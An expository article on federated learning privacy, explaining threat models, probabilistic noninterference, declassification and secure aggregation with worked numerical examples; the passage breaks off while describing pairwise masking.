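# Probabilistic noninterference and differential privacy as security properties of federated learning

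## Federated learning and who sees its messages

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data held by many parties, called clients, without pooling the data. A client may be a phone, a hospital or a bank. Each client computes something from its own records and sends the result to a central server, which combines the results to improve the model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) named the method and introduced its standard algorithm, federated averaging, in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They worked at Google and had phones in mind. People type passwords and private messages into their phones, and without federated learning, a company that wanted to use that text to improve its keyboard would have to copy it to its data centre.

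Keeping the records in place does not guarantee that nothing about them is revealed. Two properties make such a guarantee precise. Probabilistic noninterference, which comes from the study of information flow in computer programs, requires that what an observer sees have the same probability distribution whatever the secret data are. Differential privacy lets the distribution change, but only by a bounded factor. Both properties are defined relative to an observer, so applying them to federated learning requires first specifying which messages are sent and who reads them.

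### One round of training

A model here is a list of numbers called weights. A loss function measures how badly the model does on a record. The gradient of the loss is a list of the same length that gives, for each weight, how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. Moving the weights slightly against the gradient lowers the loss, and the step size η controls how far they move.

Training proceeds in rounds. Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, a long survey of the field, break a typical round into five steps:

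1. The server picks some clients from those that qualify. A phone might qualify only while it is idle, plugged in and on unmetered wi-fi.
2. These clients download the current weights and a training program.
3. Each client runs the program on its own data, which yields an update.
4. The server collects the updates and combines them. It may drop stragglers once enough clients have reported.
5. The server changes the shared model accordingly.

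In the simplest version, client k holds nₖ of the n records in the round. It computes gₖ, the gradient of its average loss at the current weights w, and sends gₖ to the server. The server then sets the new weights to w − η Σₖ (nₖ/n) gₖ, so a client with twice the records gets twice the weight. Alternatively, each client can take the step itself and send wₖ = w − ηgₖ, and the server takes the weighted average Σₖ (nₖ/n) wₖ. The result is the same because the fractions nₖ/n add up to one.

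In the second version of the algorithm, a client need not stop after a single step. In federated averaging, each client makes several passes over its data, usually in small batches, and sends the resulting weights. The extra local work reduces communication, which is the scarce resource on phones. McMahan and colleagues needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds than with the one-step method. Here, "update" means either kind of message, the gradient or the locally trained weights.

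The records stay on the client, along with the intermediate weights and any random choices the training program made, such as the order of the batches. In each round it joins, the client sends the server an update containing one number for every weight in the model. The server also needs nₖ to weight the average, and it can ordinarily tell which clients answered and when. It doesn't need to know who sent which update to compute the average, and McMahan and colleagues suggested that clients could send their updates through an anonymising network such as Tor.

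### Three clients and one number each

Suppose three clients hold 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The model is a single weight w, and the loss on a record x is ½(w − x)², which is smallest when w equals x. Training therefore means finding the mean of the three numbers. The weight starts at 0 and the step size is 1.

The gradient of the loss is w − x, so at w = 0 the three gradients are −0.2, −0.5 and −0.8. The first client's update is 0 − 1 × (−0.2) = 0.2, and the others' updates are 0.5 and 0.8. Every client has one record, so each update counts for a third, and the new model is (0.2 + 0.5 + 0.8)/3 = 0.5. This is already the best possible value. A second round would not change it, because the gradients at 0.5 are 0.3, 0 and −0.3, which average to zero.

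Each client ran a training program and sent the server the resulting weight but not its data. The server now has the exact values of all three weights.

The server can recover each client's record at other step sizes too. With a step size of 0.1, the clients would send 0.02, 0.05 and 0.08, and the server, which knows the step size, would undo the scaling by multiplying by ten. More local training does not hide the record either. After E steps on its one record, a client's weight is x + (1 − η)^E (w − x), and the server knows everything in that expression except x, so it can solve for x. Having more records does help. If a client had a thousand numbers, the server could recover only their mean, because the update to a one-weight model is a single number. But an update to a model with ten million weights consists of ten million numbers, so it can reveal much more than a mean.

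McMahan and colleagues argued that an update can never contain more information than the raw data and will generally contain much less. The first claim is a theorem (the data processing inequality: computing on data cannot add information about it), but it only sets an upper limit, and the three clients above reach it. In a footnote, they gave a more practical example, in which a model's inputs only mark which words occur in a text and the non-zero entries of the gradient reveal exactly which words the user typed. They expected the sum of many gradients from a dense neural network to be harder to attack, but acknowledged that attacks were still possible. Avent and colleagues write that the basic method comes with "no formal guarantee of privacy".

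### Who is looking

An observer's view is everything it sees during a run: messages, outputs, timing, and its own data and random choices. The same round gives different parties very different views. The table is written from the standpoint of the client that holds 0.8 and assumes that everyone knows there are three clients with equal weight.

| Observer | What it sees | What it can work out about the client holding 0.8 |
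|---|---|---|
| The server | 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and the new model | The number itself |
| The client holding 0.2 | Its own number, the models 0 and 0.5 | That this client and the remaining one hold 1.3 between them |
| The clients holding 0.2 and 0.5, colluding | Their two numbers, the models 0 and 0.5 | 1.5 − 0.7 = 0.8, the number itself |
| A stranger | The final model, 0.5 | That all three numbers add up to 1.5 |

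"The server" here includes anyone with full access to the machine, whether an administrator or an intruder. The engineer who ordered the training falls between the server and the stranger, and may see the models from many runs with different settings. Avent and colleagues call the choice of what to release to the engineer an important design question. The finished model may end up on hundreds of millions of devices, where some strangers can only query it, while others can break into the device and read the weights.

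An observer can learn much more from several models than from one. If the client with 0.8 joins only in the second round, the first model is 0.35, the mean of 0.2 and 0.5, and the second is 0.5. Anyone who sees both models and knows how many clients took part in each round can compute 3 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.35 = 0.8. The threat model of *PRoVeFL* (2026), a protocol for combining updates, includes clients that try this kind of comparison between successive global models.

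Collusion between clients and the server matters only when a protocol hides individual updates, because in plain federated averaging the server already sees them all. Secure aggregation, for example, is a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the sum of the updates. The server alone then learns 1.5, but the server together with two of the clients learns 0.8 again. Designers disagree about whether to plan for such collusion. The main threat model in *Combining Homomorphic Encryption and Differential Privacy in Federated Learning* (2026) assumes that clients may collude but the server does not, on the grounds that large, heavily regulated organisations tend to run the servers while clients may be anonymous. (Homomorphic encryption allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers.) An appendix drops this assumption and combines the views of the server and all clients but one. The colluding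 parties then also learn who the honest clients are, since the server chooses the clients for every round.

### Following the protocol, or not

An honest-but-curious party follows the protocol but studies whatever it receives. Daly, Eichner and colleagues (2024), in *Federated Learning in Practice*, explain that this models a real attacker who cannot deploy new code on the server but can store and process all the data that arrives there. A malicious party may deviate from the protocol in any way, such as by sending false messages, leaving some out, or inventing participants.

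Suppose three clients send 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. Under secure aggregation, an honest-but-curious server learns only their sum, 1.5. A malicious server can invent two clients that both send 0 and invite only the real client with 0.8, so the sum reveals that client's value. This is a Sybil attack, and in 2024 Daly and colleagues still considered a robust defence that works at scale an open problem. A malicious client learns less. The client with 0.2 could send 20 instead and raise the averaged model to 7.1, ruining it, but would still learn only that the other two values add up to 1.3.

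Researchers disagree about how seriously to take a malicious server. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025), which studies attempts to rebuild training data from updates, assumes that the server is honest but curious. It argues that most deployed systems rest on this assumption, and that a server that tampers with the model leaves anomalies that clients can detect. *No More Guessing* (2026) assumes that clients apply whatever weights they receive without checking them, and that the server alters those weights to make the updates more revealing. The two positions are compatible, because a client can detect tampering if its software checks for it, but federated averaging does not require that check.

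A claim that a system is private therefore depends heavily on which observer its designers had in mind. In *Local Layer-wise Differential Privacy in Federated Learning* (2026), the server is fully trusted and the threat is curious clients, so a server that reads 0.8 from an update does not violate the privacy guarantee. *PRoVeFL* uses two or more servers, at least one of which must be honest, and allows any number of malicious clients. A proof for the first setting would not be enough for someone concerned about the second.

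### Phones, hospitals and banks

Avent and colleagues distinguish cross-device from cross-silo federated learning. In the cross-device setting, the clients are phones or similar devices. There are between a million and ten billion of them, of which perhaps 50 to 5,000 take part in any one round. A given phone will probably take part only once, and 5% or more of the clients in a round drop out before it ends. In the cross-silo setting, the clients are organisations, typically between 2 and 100. The server can identify each one, and each may take part in every round.

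What observers can do depends on whether the clients are hospitals or phones. A hospital may see every intermediate model, a phone only one or two. With four hospitals, "all clients but one" means three institutions pooling what they have seen, which is plausible. The same collusion among thousands of phones is hard to imagine unless the server has fabricated most of them. Hiding a phone's data roughly means hiding one person, whereas a hospital's data covers thousands of patients, each of whom may want protection from the other hospitals and from the server.

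Federated learning is most firmly established on phones. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) lists Google's Android keyboard, Gboard, and Apple's Siri and QuickType keyboard among the products with models trained this way. One Gboard training run for Japanese used 6,500 phones a round for 3,000 rounds over 38 days, and 8.5 million phones contributed.

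In Google's newer system, phones upload encrypted training data, and the server computes gradients inside trusted execution environments, protected areas of a processor that hide their memory from the machine's operator. The operator sees which uploads go into each round and whatever results the published program releases, but no updates. Although the data leaves the phone, Daly and colleagues still call this federated learning, under a definition they proposed in 2024 that is based on the client's control over its data and no longer on where the data is stored.

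Much of the work among organisations is still at the trial stage. Fred Hutch (2026), one of four US cancer centres in a joint alliance, reports eight pilot projects in which each centre trains on its own de-identified patient records and sends back model weights and performance measures. Swift (2025), the cooperative that carries payment messages between banks, tested federated fraud detection with 13 financial institutions on ten million artificial transactions. The shared model caught known frauds twice as well as one trained on a single institution's data, and Swift planned to test on real transactions next. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Fraud Detection in Payment Transactions with NVIDIA FLARE* (Roth, Tickoo and colleagues, 2026), which Daly and colleagues cite for fraud detection on data held by banks, simulated five banks with wholly synthetic records.

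The same gap exists in medical research. Six of the 68 studies in the review *Federated learning in cancer imaging* ran across real, separate sites. In the broader review *Federated Learning in Healthcare Ethics*, 13% of studies reported clinical deployment. The confusion is common enough that Santos and Keane (2026), in *Federated Learning Authenticity Standard for Healthcare*, want authors to state in the abstract, on a six-level scale, how real their federation was.

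In 36 of the 68 studies in the cancer-imaging review, keeping the data local was the only privacy measure. Regulators use the same reasoning. According to the European Data Protection Supervisor's *TechDispatch #1/2025* (2025), federated learning mitigates privacy risks because the raw data remains at its source. The three clients' records also stayed at their source, but the server could still recover all of them after one round. What would have to be true of such a run for us to say that it leaks nothing about a client?

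## Noninterference and its probabilistic form

Noninterference comes from work on computers shared by people with different security clearances. In *Security Policies and Security Models*, Goguen and Meseguer (1982) proposed that one group of users is safely separated from another if nothing the first group does affects what the second can see, and they called this property noninterference.

They treat the computer as a machine that is always in one of a set of states. One function takes the current state, a user and a command, and gives the next state. Another gives what a particular user sees in a particular state. A history w is a list of commands, each labelled with the user who issued it. Let see(u, w) be what user u sees after the machine has run through w from its initial state, and let purge(w) be the same history without the commands of a group G. The group G does not interfere with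 u if

see(u, w) = see(u, purge(w)) for every possible history w.

Suppose G can create, change and delete a file that doesn't exist at the start. If G does not interfere with u, then u always gets the answer that the file doesn't exist, even after G has created it.

Later writers call the protected side "high" and the visible side "low". Removing the high commands from two histories with the same low commands leaves identical histories, so under noninterference a low user cannot tell one series of high commands from another. For a program that reads data and produces a result, noninterference therefore usually means that changing the high inputs does not change the low outputs.

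In a federated round, a client's records are the high input and the server's view is the low output. When the three clients hold 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, changing the first client's number to 0.3 changes its message from 0.2 to 0.3. Those two runs are enough to show that the client interferes with the server.

### Why one run is not enough

Showing the leak required two runs because one run is not enough to tell whether a client leaks. For example, an honest client that holds 0.2 produces the same log as a faulty client that always sends 0.2, but only the honest client leaks its value.

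Other security rules are easier to check because each run can be judged on its own. For example, the log of a single run shows whether that run obeyed the rule "never write to the network after reading a file". *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) calls such a rule a trace property, meaning a set of acceptable runs. A system satisfies it if all the system's runs belong to the set. Noninterference is a property of the whole set of runs, which the paper calls a hyperproperty, because whether a run is acceptable depends on what happens in another run, the one without the high commands. Testers can therefore refute noninterference with two well-chosen runs, but they can't establish it from logs unless the logs cover every case.

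A system can also lose noninterference when a programmer fills in the details of its specification. Clarkson and Schneider imagine a specification that lets a system output 0, 1 or a secret bit h. The possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever h is, so the output seems independent of the secret. But a system that always outputs h meets the specification and reveals the secret. This cannot happen with a trace property, because the specification already allows every run of the finished system.

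### Unwinding

A proof of noninterference has to cover histories of any length. Noce (2026) gives this as the reason for unwinding, a technique that replaces the condition on whole histories with conditions on single commands. In the version by Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, the prover first decides, for each user u, which states "look the same" to u. Three conditions must then hold:

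1. If two states look the same to u, a command from u produces the same output in both.
2. If two states look the same to u, they still do after the same command has run in both.
3. A command from someone who must not interfere with u leads to a state that looks the same to u as the state before it.

These conditions suffice because the full history and the purged history, run from the same state, continue to look alike to u. Condition 2 ensures this when the next command may affect u and both runs execute it. Condition 3 ensures it when the command cannot affect u and only the full run executes it. Condition 1 then guarantees that any command u issues produces the same output in both runs.

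For example, a machine might have a public cell and a private cell. The low user can read the public cell and add one to it, and the high user can write any number into the private cell. Two states look the same to the low user if their public cells agree. Such states give the low user the same reading, they still look the same after the low user adds one, and writing to the private cell does not change the public cell. These three facts together show that noninterference holds for every history. If the designer adds a command that lets the low user copy the private cell into the public one, condition 2 fails, because the public cells can agree before the copy and differ after it.

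Rushby also proved that, for ordinary hierarchies of clearances, every secure machine satisfies the three conditions for some choice of which states look the same.

### When the machine flips coins

So far a history has fixed exactly what each user sees, but many programs don't behave like that. Some have several threads, and the result can depend on the order in which the scheduler runs them. Others, including most programs that train models, draw random numbers.

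One repair, possibilistic noninterference, is to require that changing the high inputs leave the set of possible low outputs unchanged. *Confinement Properties for Multi-Threaded Programs* (Smith and Volpano, 1999) shows how little this guarantees. Let x be a secret number from 1 to 100 and y a public variable. One thread sets y to x, and another sets y to a random number from 1 to 100. Whatever x is, y can end up as any number from 1 to 100, so the program passes. But if a fair coin decides which thread goes first, y ends up equal to x with probability 0.505 and equal to any other given number with probability 0.005. An observer can therefore learn x after a few runs by seeing which value recurs.

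A compiler could catch that program because it assigns a secret directly to a public variable. *Probabilistic Noninterference in a Concurrent Language*, by Volpano and Smith, gives a less obvious program that contains no such assignment. Their earlier type system, a set of rules that a compiler can check, accepts this program. The secret x is 0 or 1, and y is public.

- Thread A: if x = 1, idle for two steps. Then, in either case, set y to 1.
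- Thread B: idle for one step, then set y to 0.

A fair coin flip determines which thread moves at each step. Either thread may finish last whatever the value of x, so y may end as 0 or 1.

The probabilities, however, depend on x. The later assignment overwrites the earlier one, so y ends as 1 exactly when thread A finishes last. Checking whether x = 1 takes one step, so thread A takes two steps if x = 0 and four if x = 1, while thread B always takes two.

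Suppose x = 0. Three coin flips decide which thread finishes first, since one of the threads must get at least two of them. In four of the eight equally likely sequences (AAA, AAB, ABA and BAA), thread A gets at least two steps, so it finishes first and y ends as 0. In the other four, y ends as 1, so y ends as 1 with probability 1/2.

Now suppose x = 1. Five flips settle the race, because if thread A gets fewer than four of them, thread B gets at least two. Of the 32 sequences, thread A finishes first only in those that give it four or five steps. One sequence consists entirely of A's and five contain a single B, which makes six. In the remaining 26, y ends as 1, so the probability is 26/32, or 13/16. (A thread may finish before all the flips are used up, in which case the leftover flips have no effect.)

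An observer of y should see about 81 ones in a hundred runs if x = 1 and about 50 if x = 0. The secret x changes how long thread A takes, and thread B acts as a clock. A final value of 0 for y is 8/3 times as likely if x = 0 as if x = 1. Differential privacy limits ratios of this kind.

### The same distribution after every step

Probabilistic noninterference requires that changing the high inputs leave the joint probability distribution of the low outputs unchanged. The distribution must be joint because outputs that reveal nothing individually can reveal a secret together. An example is a pair of public bits, each a fair coin flip, that are equal if the secret is 1 and opposite if it is 0.

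To make this provable, Volpano and Smith model a run as a Markov chain, a random process whose next state depends only on its present one. A state consists of the code each thread still has to run and the contents of memory. When n threads remain, the scheduler picks each with probability 1/n. A matrix T holds the probability of each transition between states. If the row vector s gives the current probability of each state, then sT gives the probabilities one step later and sTᵏ those after k steps. Although the run is random, s and T determine this sequence of distributions, so two such sequences can be compared much as Goguen and Meseguer compared two runs.

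Call two distributions equivalent, written s ~ s′, if they become equal once the secret variables are erased. States that differ only in secret variables then count as one, and their probabilities add up. If x = 0, y = 0 and x = 1, y = 0 each have probability 1/4, erasing x leaves y = 0 with probability 1/2. In Smith and Volpano's formulation, a program satisfies probabilistic noninterference if

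s ~ s′ implies sT ~ s′T.

Two runs that start with the same public data then have equivalent distributions after any number of steps. This is condition 2 of the unwinding method, with distributions in place of states.

The two-thread program violates this definition at the first step. With probability 1/2, thread A moves first. It then has only "set y to 1" left to run if x = 0, but also has two idle steps left if x = 1. The remaining code counts as part of the visible state, so the distributions already differ even though y has not changed. The definition is stricter than a comparison of final values, but it also allows proofs that proceed one step at a time.

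Volpano and Smith prove that a program satisfies probabilistic noninterference if it obeys certain rules. Assignments to low variables and the conditions of open-ended ("while") loops may use only low variables. An "if" statement whose condition involves a high variable may not contain open-ended loops or assignments to low variables. It must also be placed inside a new command, "protect", which runs the whole statement as a single step so that no other thread can interrupt it. A loop with a secret but fixed number of repetitions needs the same protection. Open-ended loops may not appear inside "protect", because one that never finished would stop every other thread from running.

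The proof starts with a single thread that obeys the rules and two memories that agree on the low variables. After one step, the thread has the same remaining code in both cases, and the memories still agree on the low variables. The scheduler picks each thread with the same probability in both runs, so the result also holds for the whole program when it starts in a known state. It extends to any other starting distribution because that distribution is a weighted mixture of known states, and multiplying by T preserves mixtures.

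When thread A's conditional is inside "protect", the thread takes two steps and y ends as 1 with probability 1/2, whatever the value of x. Thread B can no longer observe anything that depends on x.

Smith's *A New Type System for Secure Information Flow* later relaxed these strict rules. Secrets may control a loop as long as the same thread doesn't assign to a public variable afterwards. For example, a thread that loops while x = 0 and then sets y to 5 is illegal, since another thread could wait a while and look at y. Smith also lets the programmer pad a conditional with idle steps until both branches take equally long. If thread A also idles for two steps when x = 0, it takes four steps in either case.

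| Version of the program | Steps of thread A if x = 0 / x = 1 | Probability that y ends as 1 if x = 0 / x = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 / 4 | 1/2 / 13/16 |
| With "protect" | 2 / 2 | 1/2 / 1/2 |
| With padding | 4 / 4 | 13/16 / 13/16 |

Both repairs work, even though y is far from uniform in the padded version. The distribution of y can be anything, as long as it doesn't depend on the secret.

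### Other schedulers and other moments

The proof relies on a scheduler that chooses at random with fixed probabilities. Sabelfeld and Sands, in *Probabilistic Noninterference for Multi-threaded Programs*, object that programming languages usually leave scheduling open, so a proof for one scheduler may not hold on a machine that uses another. They define a form of the property that holds for any scheduler, using a probabilistic bisimulation. This groups program states into classes so that states in the same class look alike to the observer and have the same total probability of moving into any given class. They also show that secure pieces combine into secure programs, so each piece can be proved secure separately. In federated learning the server does much of the scheduling because it picks the clients for each round, so a guarantee that assumed fair picks would be of little use against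 a malicious server.

In *Formalizing Probabilistic Noninterference*, Popescu, Hölzl and Nipkow checked a large part of this theory in about 8,000 lines with the proof assistant Isabelle, because earlier proofs had been very informal. Unlike the languages in earlier work, theirs lets the threads themselves make random choices. Popescu and Hölzl published the proofs in an online archive as *Probabilistic Noninterference* (2014).

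Definitions of probabilistic noninterference can be separated by when the observer looks. End security requires that the secret not affect the distribution of the final public memory, and any-moment security requires the same after every number of steps. A strong form of bisimulation implies any-moment security, which implies end security. Suppose a thread does a calculation whose running time depends on a secret, then sets a public variable to 4. On its own it satisfies end security, because the result is always 4. If it runs alongside a thread that sets the same variable to 5, it leaks, because the secret affects which assignment comes last. A component can therefore satisfy end security and still be unsafe inside a larger system.

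End security is appropriate for an observer who sees only the finished model. The server sees every round, and even any-moment security is too weak against it, because that property compares runs at only one moment at a time. Suppose the server sees a coin flip in round one. In round two it sees the same result again if the secret is 1 and a fresh flip if the secret is 0. Heads and tails are equally likely in each round whatever the secret is, but a server that records both results learns that the secret is 0 if they differ. Security against an observer with memory therefore requires the distribution of the entire view to be the same whatever the secret is.

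Differences like these also appear in practice. Nelson, Bornholt and colleagues compared the noninterference specifications of a range of formally verified systems and found that they differ, often in small ways. This makes it harder to say what each system guarantees, and a claim that a system has been proved noninterfering means little without the definition used.

### Users who act on what they have seen

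All of these program definitions treat the secret as a value that exists before the run begins. People and machines that talk to a program during the run can do more. O'Neill, Clarkson and Chong, in *Information-Flow Security for Interactive Programs*, take up an example by Wittbold and Johnson in which a program repeats the following steps:

1. It flips a coin, x, and shows the result (0 or 1) to the high user.
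2. It reads a bit, y, from the high user.
3. It sends the low user x xor y, which is 1 if the two bits differ and 0 if they are equal.

The coin x completely hides the high input y from the low user, but the high user sees x before entering y. To send the bit z, the high user enters z xor x, and the low user receives x xor z xor x, which is z. The high user can send any message this way while the inputs stay secret.

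O'Neill and colleagues conclude that a system should protect the user's strategy, the rule that determines the next input from everything the user has seen and entered so far. Their version of probabilistic noninterference requires that, for any fixed low strategy, every sequence of low events have the same probability under all high strategies. The coin program violates this property, but it would satisfy it if it stopped showing the coin to the high user, who could then no longer cancel out the mask. A simple type system designed for programs without interaction also enforces the new property.

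Strategies matter in federated learning because a client is an interactive user. With a step size of 0.1, a client that holds x answers the model w with 0.9w + 0.1x, so its answer depends on both its secret and a model the server chooses. The server in *No More Guessing*, which alters the weights to get more revealing updates, is a low user with a strategy. The client leaks nothing to such a server only if the distribution of its answers doesn't depend on x, whatever models the server sends and however it adapts them to earlier answers.

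### What an observer can learn

Probabilistic noninterference can also be stated in terms of belief. Let q(v | x) be the probability that an observer sees the view v when the secret is x, with the public inputs held fixed. Suppose that before the run the observer gives each possible secret x a probability π(x), called the prior. By Bayes' rule, its probability for x after seeing v is

π(x) q(v | x) / Σ π(x′) q(v | x′),

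where the sum runs over all possible secrets x′. If q(v | x) is the same for every secret, it cancels and leaves π(x), so the observer believes exactly what it believed before. If instead q(v | x) differs between two secrets for some view v, an observer who considered those two equally likely and ruled out all others would change its mind on seeing v. Probabilistic noninterference therefore holds exactly when the view is independent of the secret under every prior.

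In the two-thread program, an observer who initially gives x = 1 a probability of 1/2 raises it to 13/21 (about 0.62) after seeing y = 1 and lowers it to 3/11 (about 0.27) after seeing y = 0. In a program that satisfies the definition of O'Neill and colleagues, no observation makes a low user's beliefs about the high strategy more accurate, and the information flow is exactly zero bits.

A client could achieve probabilistic noninterference for a single message. Suppose a client that holds 0.2 draws a random number r, uniformly between 0 and 1, and sends only the fractional part of 0.2 + r. The message is uniform between 0 and 1, as it would be if the client held 0.8, so the server learns nothing about the client's number from it. But if the client used the same r to send a second number, the difference between the two messages would reveal the difference between the numbers.

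Noninterference does not prevent a client from inferring other clients' data from what it already knows. The client that holds 0.2 may know that the three numbers tend to be close together and guess the others before training starts. Noninterference guarantees only that the run gives the client no further information about them.

Because the two distributions are equal, even an observer with unlimited computing power cannot tell them apart. Public-key encryption cannot guarantee this, since the ciphertext depends on the message and only the difficulty of decryption keeps the message hidden. Protocols that use public-key encryption therefore need a weaker version of the property, in which no feasible computation can tell the two distributions apart.

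### Channels outside the model

A proof covers only what the model lets the observer see. In Goguen and Meseguer's machine, the output function contains everything the system gives a user, though they note that users can presumably learn things in other ways. In Volpano and Smith's model, threads can notice a delay only through the order in which other threads run, so a protected block appears to take one step however long it really takes. Someone outside with a stopwatch can still measure the real time. Volpano and Smith mention Paul Kocher's attack on the RSA cipher, in which an attacker works out a private key from how long certain calculations take. Such delays can depend on low-level details like the processor's cache, which no abstract model of a program includes.

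Volpano and Smith set timing leaks aside because they were considering downloaded code running on a trusted machine, whose owner can deny it access to a clock. A federated server, however, is outside the client and can time each update as it arrives. The model of O'Neill and colleagues also ignores time, but they point out that it could be included by adding a visible "tick" at every step. Programs that leak through their running time would then fail the definition.

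Goguen and Meseguer's method also does not deal with people who infer something forbidden from information they are allowed to have, and adding a clock would not fix this. If the policy permits everyone to see each new model, then working out 0.8 from the successive models 0.35 and 0.5 is such an inference.

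## Why strict noninterference rules out learning

To apply noninterference to federated learning, take the clients' records as the secret and the observer's view as the output. Let x = (x₁, …, xₙ) be the data of all n clients, where xₖ is everything client k holds, and let V(x) be the observer's view of a run on those data. The view is random, because clients shuffle their batches and the server samples clients. The system satisfies strict probabilistic noninterference for client k if

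Pr[V(x) ∈ S] = Pr[V(x′) ∈ S]

for every set S of possible views and for all x and x′ that differ only in client k's data.

*Rethinking Privacy in Machine Learning Pipelines from an Information Flow Control Perspective* (2023) gives a closely related definition for models that serve users with different access rights. If two datasets agree on everything a group of users may read, the model's output for that group must have the same distribution on both. The model can still learn from whatever the group may read. But a federated client may read only its own records, so under this definition it would get a model that it could have trained alone.

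### Changing one client at a time

Suppose the observer's view contains the final model and the system satisfies strict noninterference for every client. Take any two sets of data, say (0.2, 0.5, 0.8) and (0.9, 0.9, 0.9), and turn one into the other in steps:

1. Change the first client's number, which gives (0.9, 0.5, 0.8). Only one client's data has changed, so the view has the same distribution as before.
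2. Change the second client's number, which gives (0.9, 0.9, 0.8). The distribution again stays the same.
3. Change the third client's number, which gives (0.9, 0.9, 0.9). The distribution is still the one that belonged to (0.2, 0.5, 0.8).

With n clients there are n such steps. The model is part of the view, so its distribution is the same for both sets of data, and therefore for all possible data. Federated averaging fails at step 1, where the model changes from 0.5 to 0.73.

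A server that always publishes 0.5 satisfies the definition. Its model happens to be perfect for the original three clients but is wrong for three clients that hold 0.9. Under strict noninterference, the expected loss on any test record is the same whether the clients train on real records or on random numbers.

The proof assumes nothing about gradients, rounds or cryptography, so it applies to every protocol in which the observer sees the final model. If the observer is a client, the comparison holds that client's data fixed, because the client already knows them. The model that client 1 receives may then depend on x₁ but not on any other client's data. If all clients receive the same model, it can't depend on any client's data. It can't depend on x₂ or x₃ because client 1 sees it, and it can't depend on x₁ because client 2 sees it.

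A system can learn only if one of the proof's premises is false. One premise is that the observer sees the model. A server that adds up encrypted updates and never decrypts the result learns nothing about the clients as long as the encryption holds. But somebody has to use the model eventually, and the proof then applies to that person. Another premise is that all the clients' data are secret. The model may depend on any data that are public, but the purpose of federated learning is to learn from private data.

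Learning from private data and showing someone the result therefore requires a weaker definition that either compares fewer pairs of inputs or allows some difference between the two distributions.

### Permitting a release

Many useful programs reveal something about a secret on purpose. *Declassification*, Sabelfeld and Sands's survey of definitions for such programs, includes the example of a program that publishes the average of a list of secret salaries. The program violates noninterference because changing a salary changes the average. The remaining question is whether the program reveals anything besides the average.

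Their survey describes a way to express this by sorting the possible secrets into groups that the observer may tell apart. If a program may reveal only whether a secret number is even or odd, the even numbers form one group and the odd numbers the other, and any two numbers in the same group must look the same to the observer.

In a federated system, let R(x) be the permitted release, which is the information the observer is allowed to learn. The system satisfies noninterference up to R if V(x) and V(x′) have the same distribution whenever R(x) = R(x′) and the observer's own data are the same in x and x′. If R is constant, this is strict noninterference. If R(x) = x, the definition compares x only with itself, so every system satisfies it and it gives no protection.

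Now let R be the sum of the clients' numbers. The first step of the proof above fails, because changing one client's number changes the sum, and the definition applies only to pairs of inputs with the same sum. One such pair is (0.2, 0.5, 0.8) and (0.3, 0.4, 0.8), which both add up to 1.5. The model can therefore depend on the data, but only through the sum.

The release has to be a function of the initial data. *Dimensions of Declassification in Theory and Practice*, a set of lecture slides, shows why with a program that overwrites every salary with the first one and then publishes the average, which is now the first person's salary. Noninterference up to the original average rules out this program, because inputs with the same average can give different outputs. For example, if the salaries are replaced with the clients' numbers, (0.2, 0.5, 0.8) and (0.3, 0.4, 0.8) have the same average,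 but the program publishes 0.2 for the first and 0.3 for the second.

The same property is useful in secure multiparty computation, where several parties compute a function of their private inputs without showing them to each other. *SMT-Boosted Security Types and Correctness for Low-Level MPC* (Skalka, Baldasty and colleagues, 2026) calls it noninterference modulo output. Given the output and the colluding parties' own inputs, the messages those parties receive must not change the probability of any combination of the honest parties' inputs. The paper contrasts this with a weaker property, gradual release, which only requires that the messages before the final reveal be independent of the secrets. A protocol that revealed all three clients' numbers in its last step could satisfy gradual release.

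Cryptographers usually define security with a simulator, an algorithm that receives only the observer's own input and the permitted output and must produce a fake view with the same distribution as the real one. If a simulator exists, the real messages contain nothing that the observer couldn't have generated alone. Haagh, Karbyshev and colleagues (2018), in *Computer-aided proofs for multiparty computation with active security*, proved that the simulation and noninterference definitions are equivalent for an honest-but-curious party.

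Suppose the observer has no data of its own and may learn the sum, 1.5. The simulator picks any three numbers with that sum, such as 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, and runs the protocol on them. Noninterference up to the sum guarantees that the resulting view has the same distribution as the real one. Conversely, if a simulator exists, it receives the same information for any two inputs with the same sum, so its view has the same distribution for both. The real views match that distribution and therefore each other. The theorem assumes that the simulator can efficiently find inputs that fit the output. This is easy for a sum but might be hard for the final weights of a neural network.

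### How secure aggregation hides everything but the sum

Secure aggregation applies this idea to federated learning. The server needs only the sum of the clients' updates, so the protocol permits only that sum to be released. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017) describes the version that most later work builds on. Each pair of clients agrees on a random mask, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts, so the masks cancel when the server sums the masked updates.

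The arithmetic has to use whole numbers that wrap around, so we write the three clients' numbers in tenths, as 2, 5 and 8, and keep only remainders after division by 100. Suppose clients 1 and 2 draw the mask 37, clients 1 and 3 draw 81, and clients 2 and 3 draw 64.

| Client | Its number | Its masks | What it sends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | + 37 + 81 | 20 |
| 2 | 5 | − 37 + 64 | 32 |
| 3 | 8 | − 81 − 64 | 63 |

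The messages add up to 115, which leaves 15 after the wrap-around, so the sum is 1.5 and the new model is 0.5.

The server can't work out the individual numbers because other numbers fit the same messages equally well. If the clients had held 3, 4 and 8, and clients 1 and 2 had drawn 36 instead of 37, the server would have received the same 20, 32 and 63. For any two sets of numbers with the same sum, the possible choices of masks can be paired one-to-one so that both choices in a pair produce the same messages. All masks are equally likely, so the messages have the same distribution for both sets, which is noninterference up to the sum.

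This argument requires the probabilistic form of noninterference. *Observational Determinism for Concurrent Program Security* (Zdancewic and Myers, 2003) favors a stricter condition for programs with several threads, under which whatever the observer can see must be the same in every run, so that no random choice can carry a secret. Masked messages would fail that condition because they differ between runs on the same data, even though they hide the inputs perfectly.

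An update can have millions of entries, and each entry needs its own masks. To avoid sending so many random numbers, each pair of clients agrees on a short seed using Diffie–Hellman key agreement, a public-key method. Both clients then expand the seed into masks with a pseudorandom generator.

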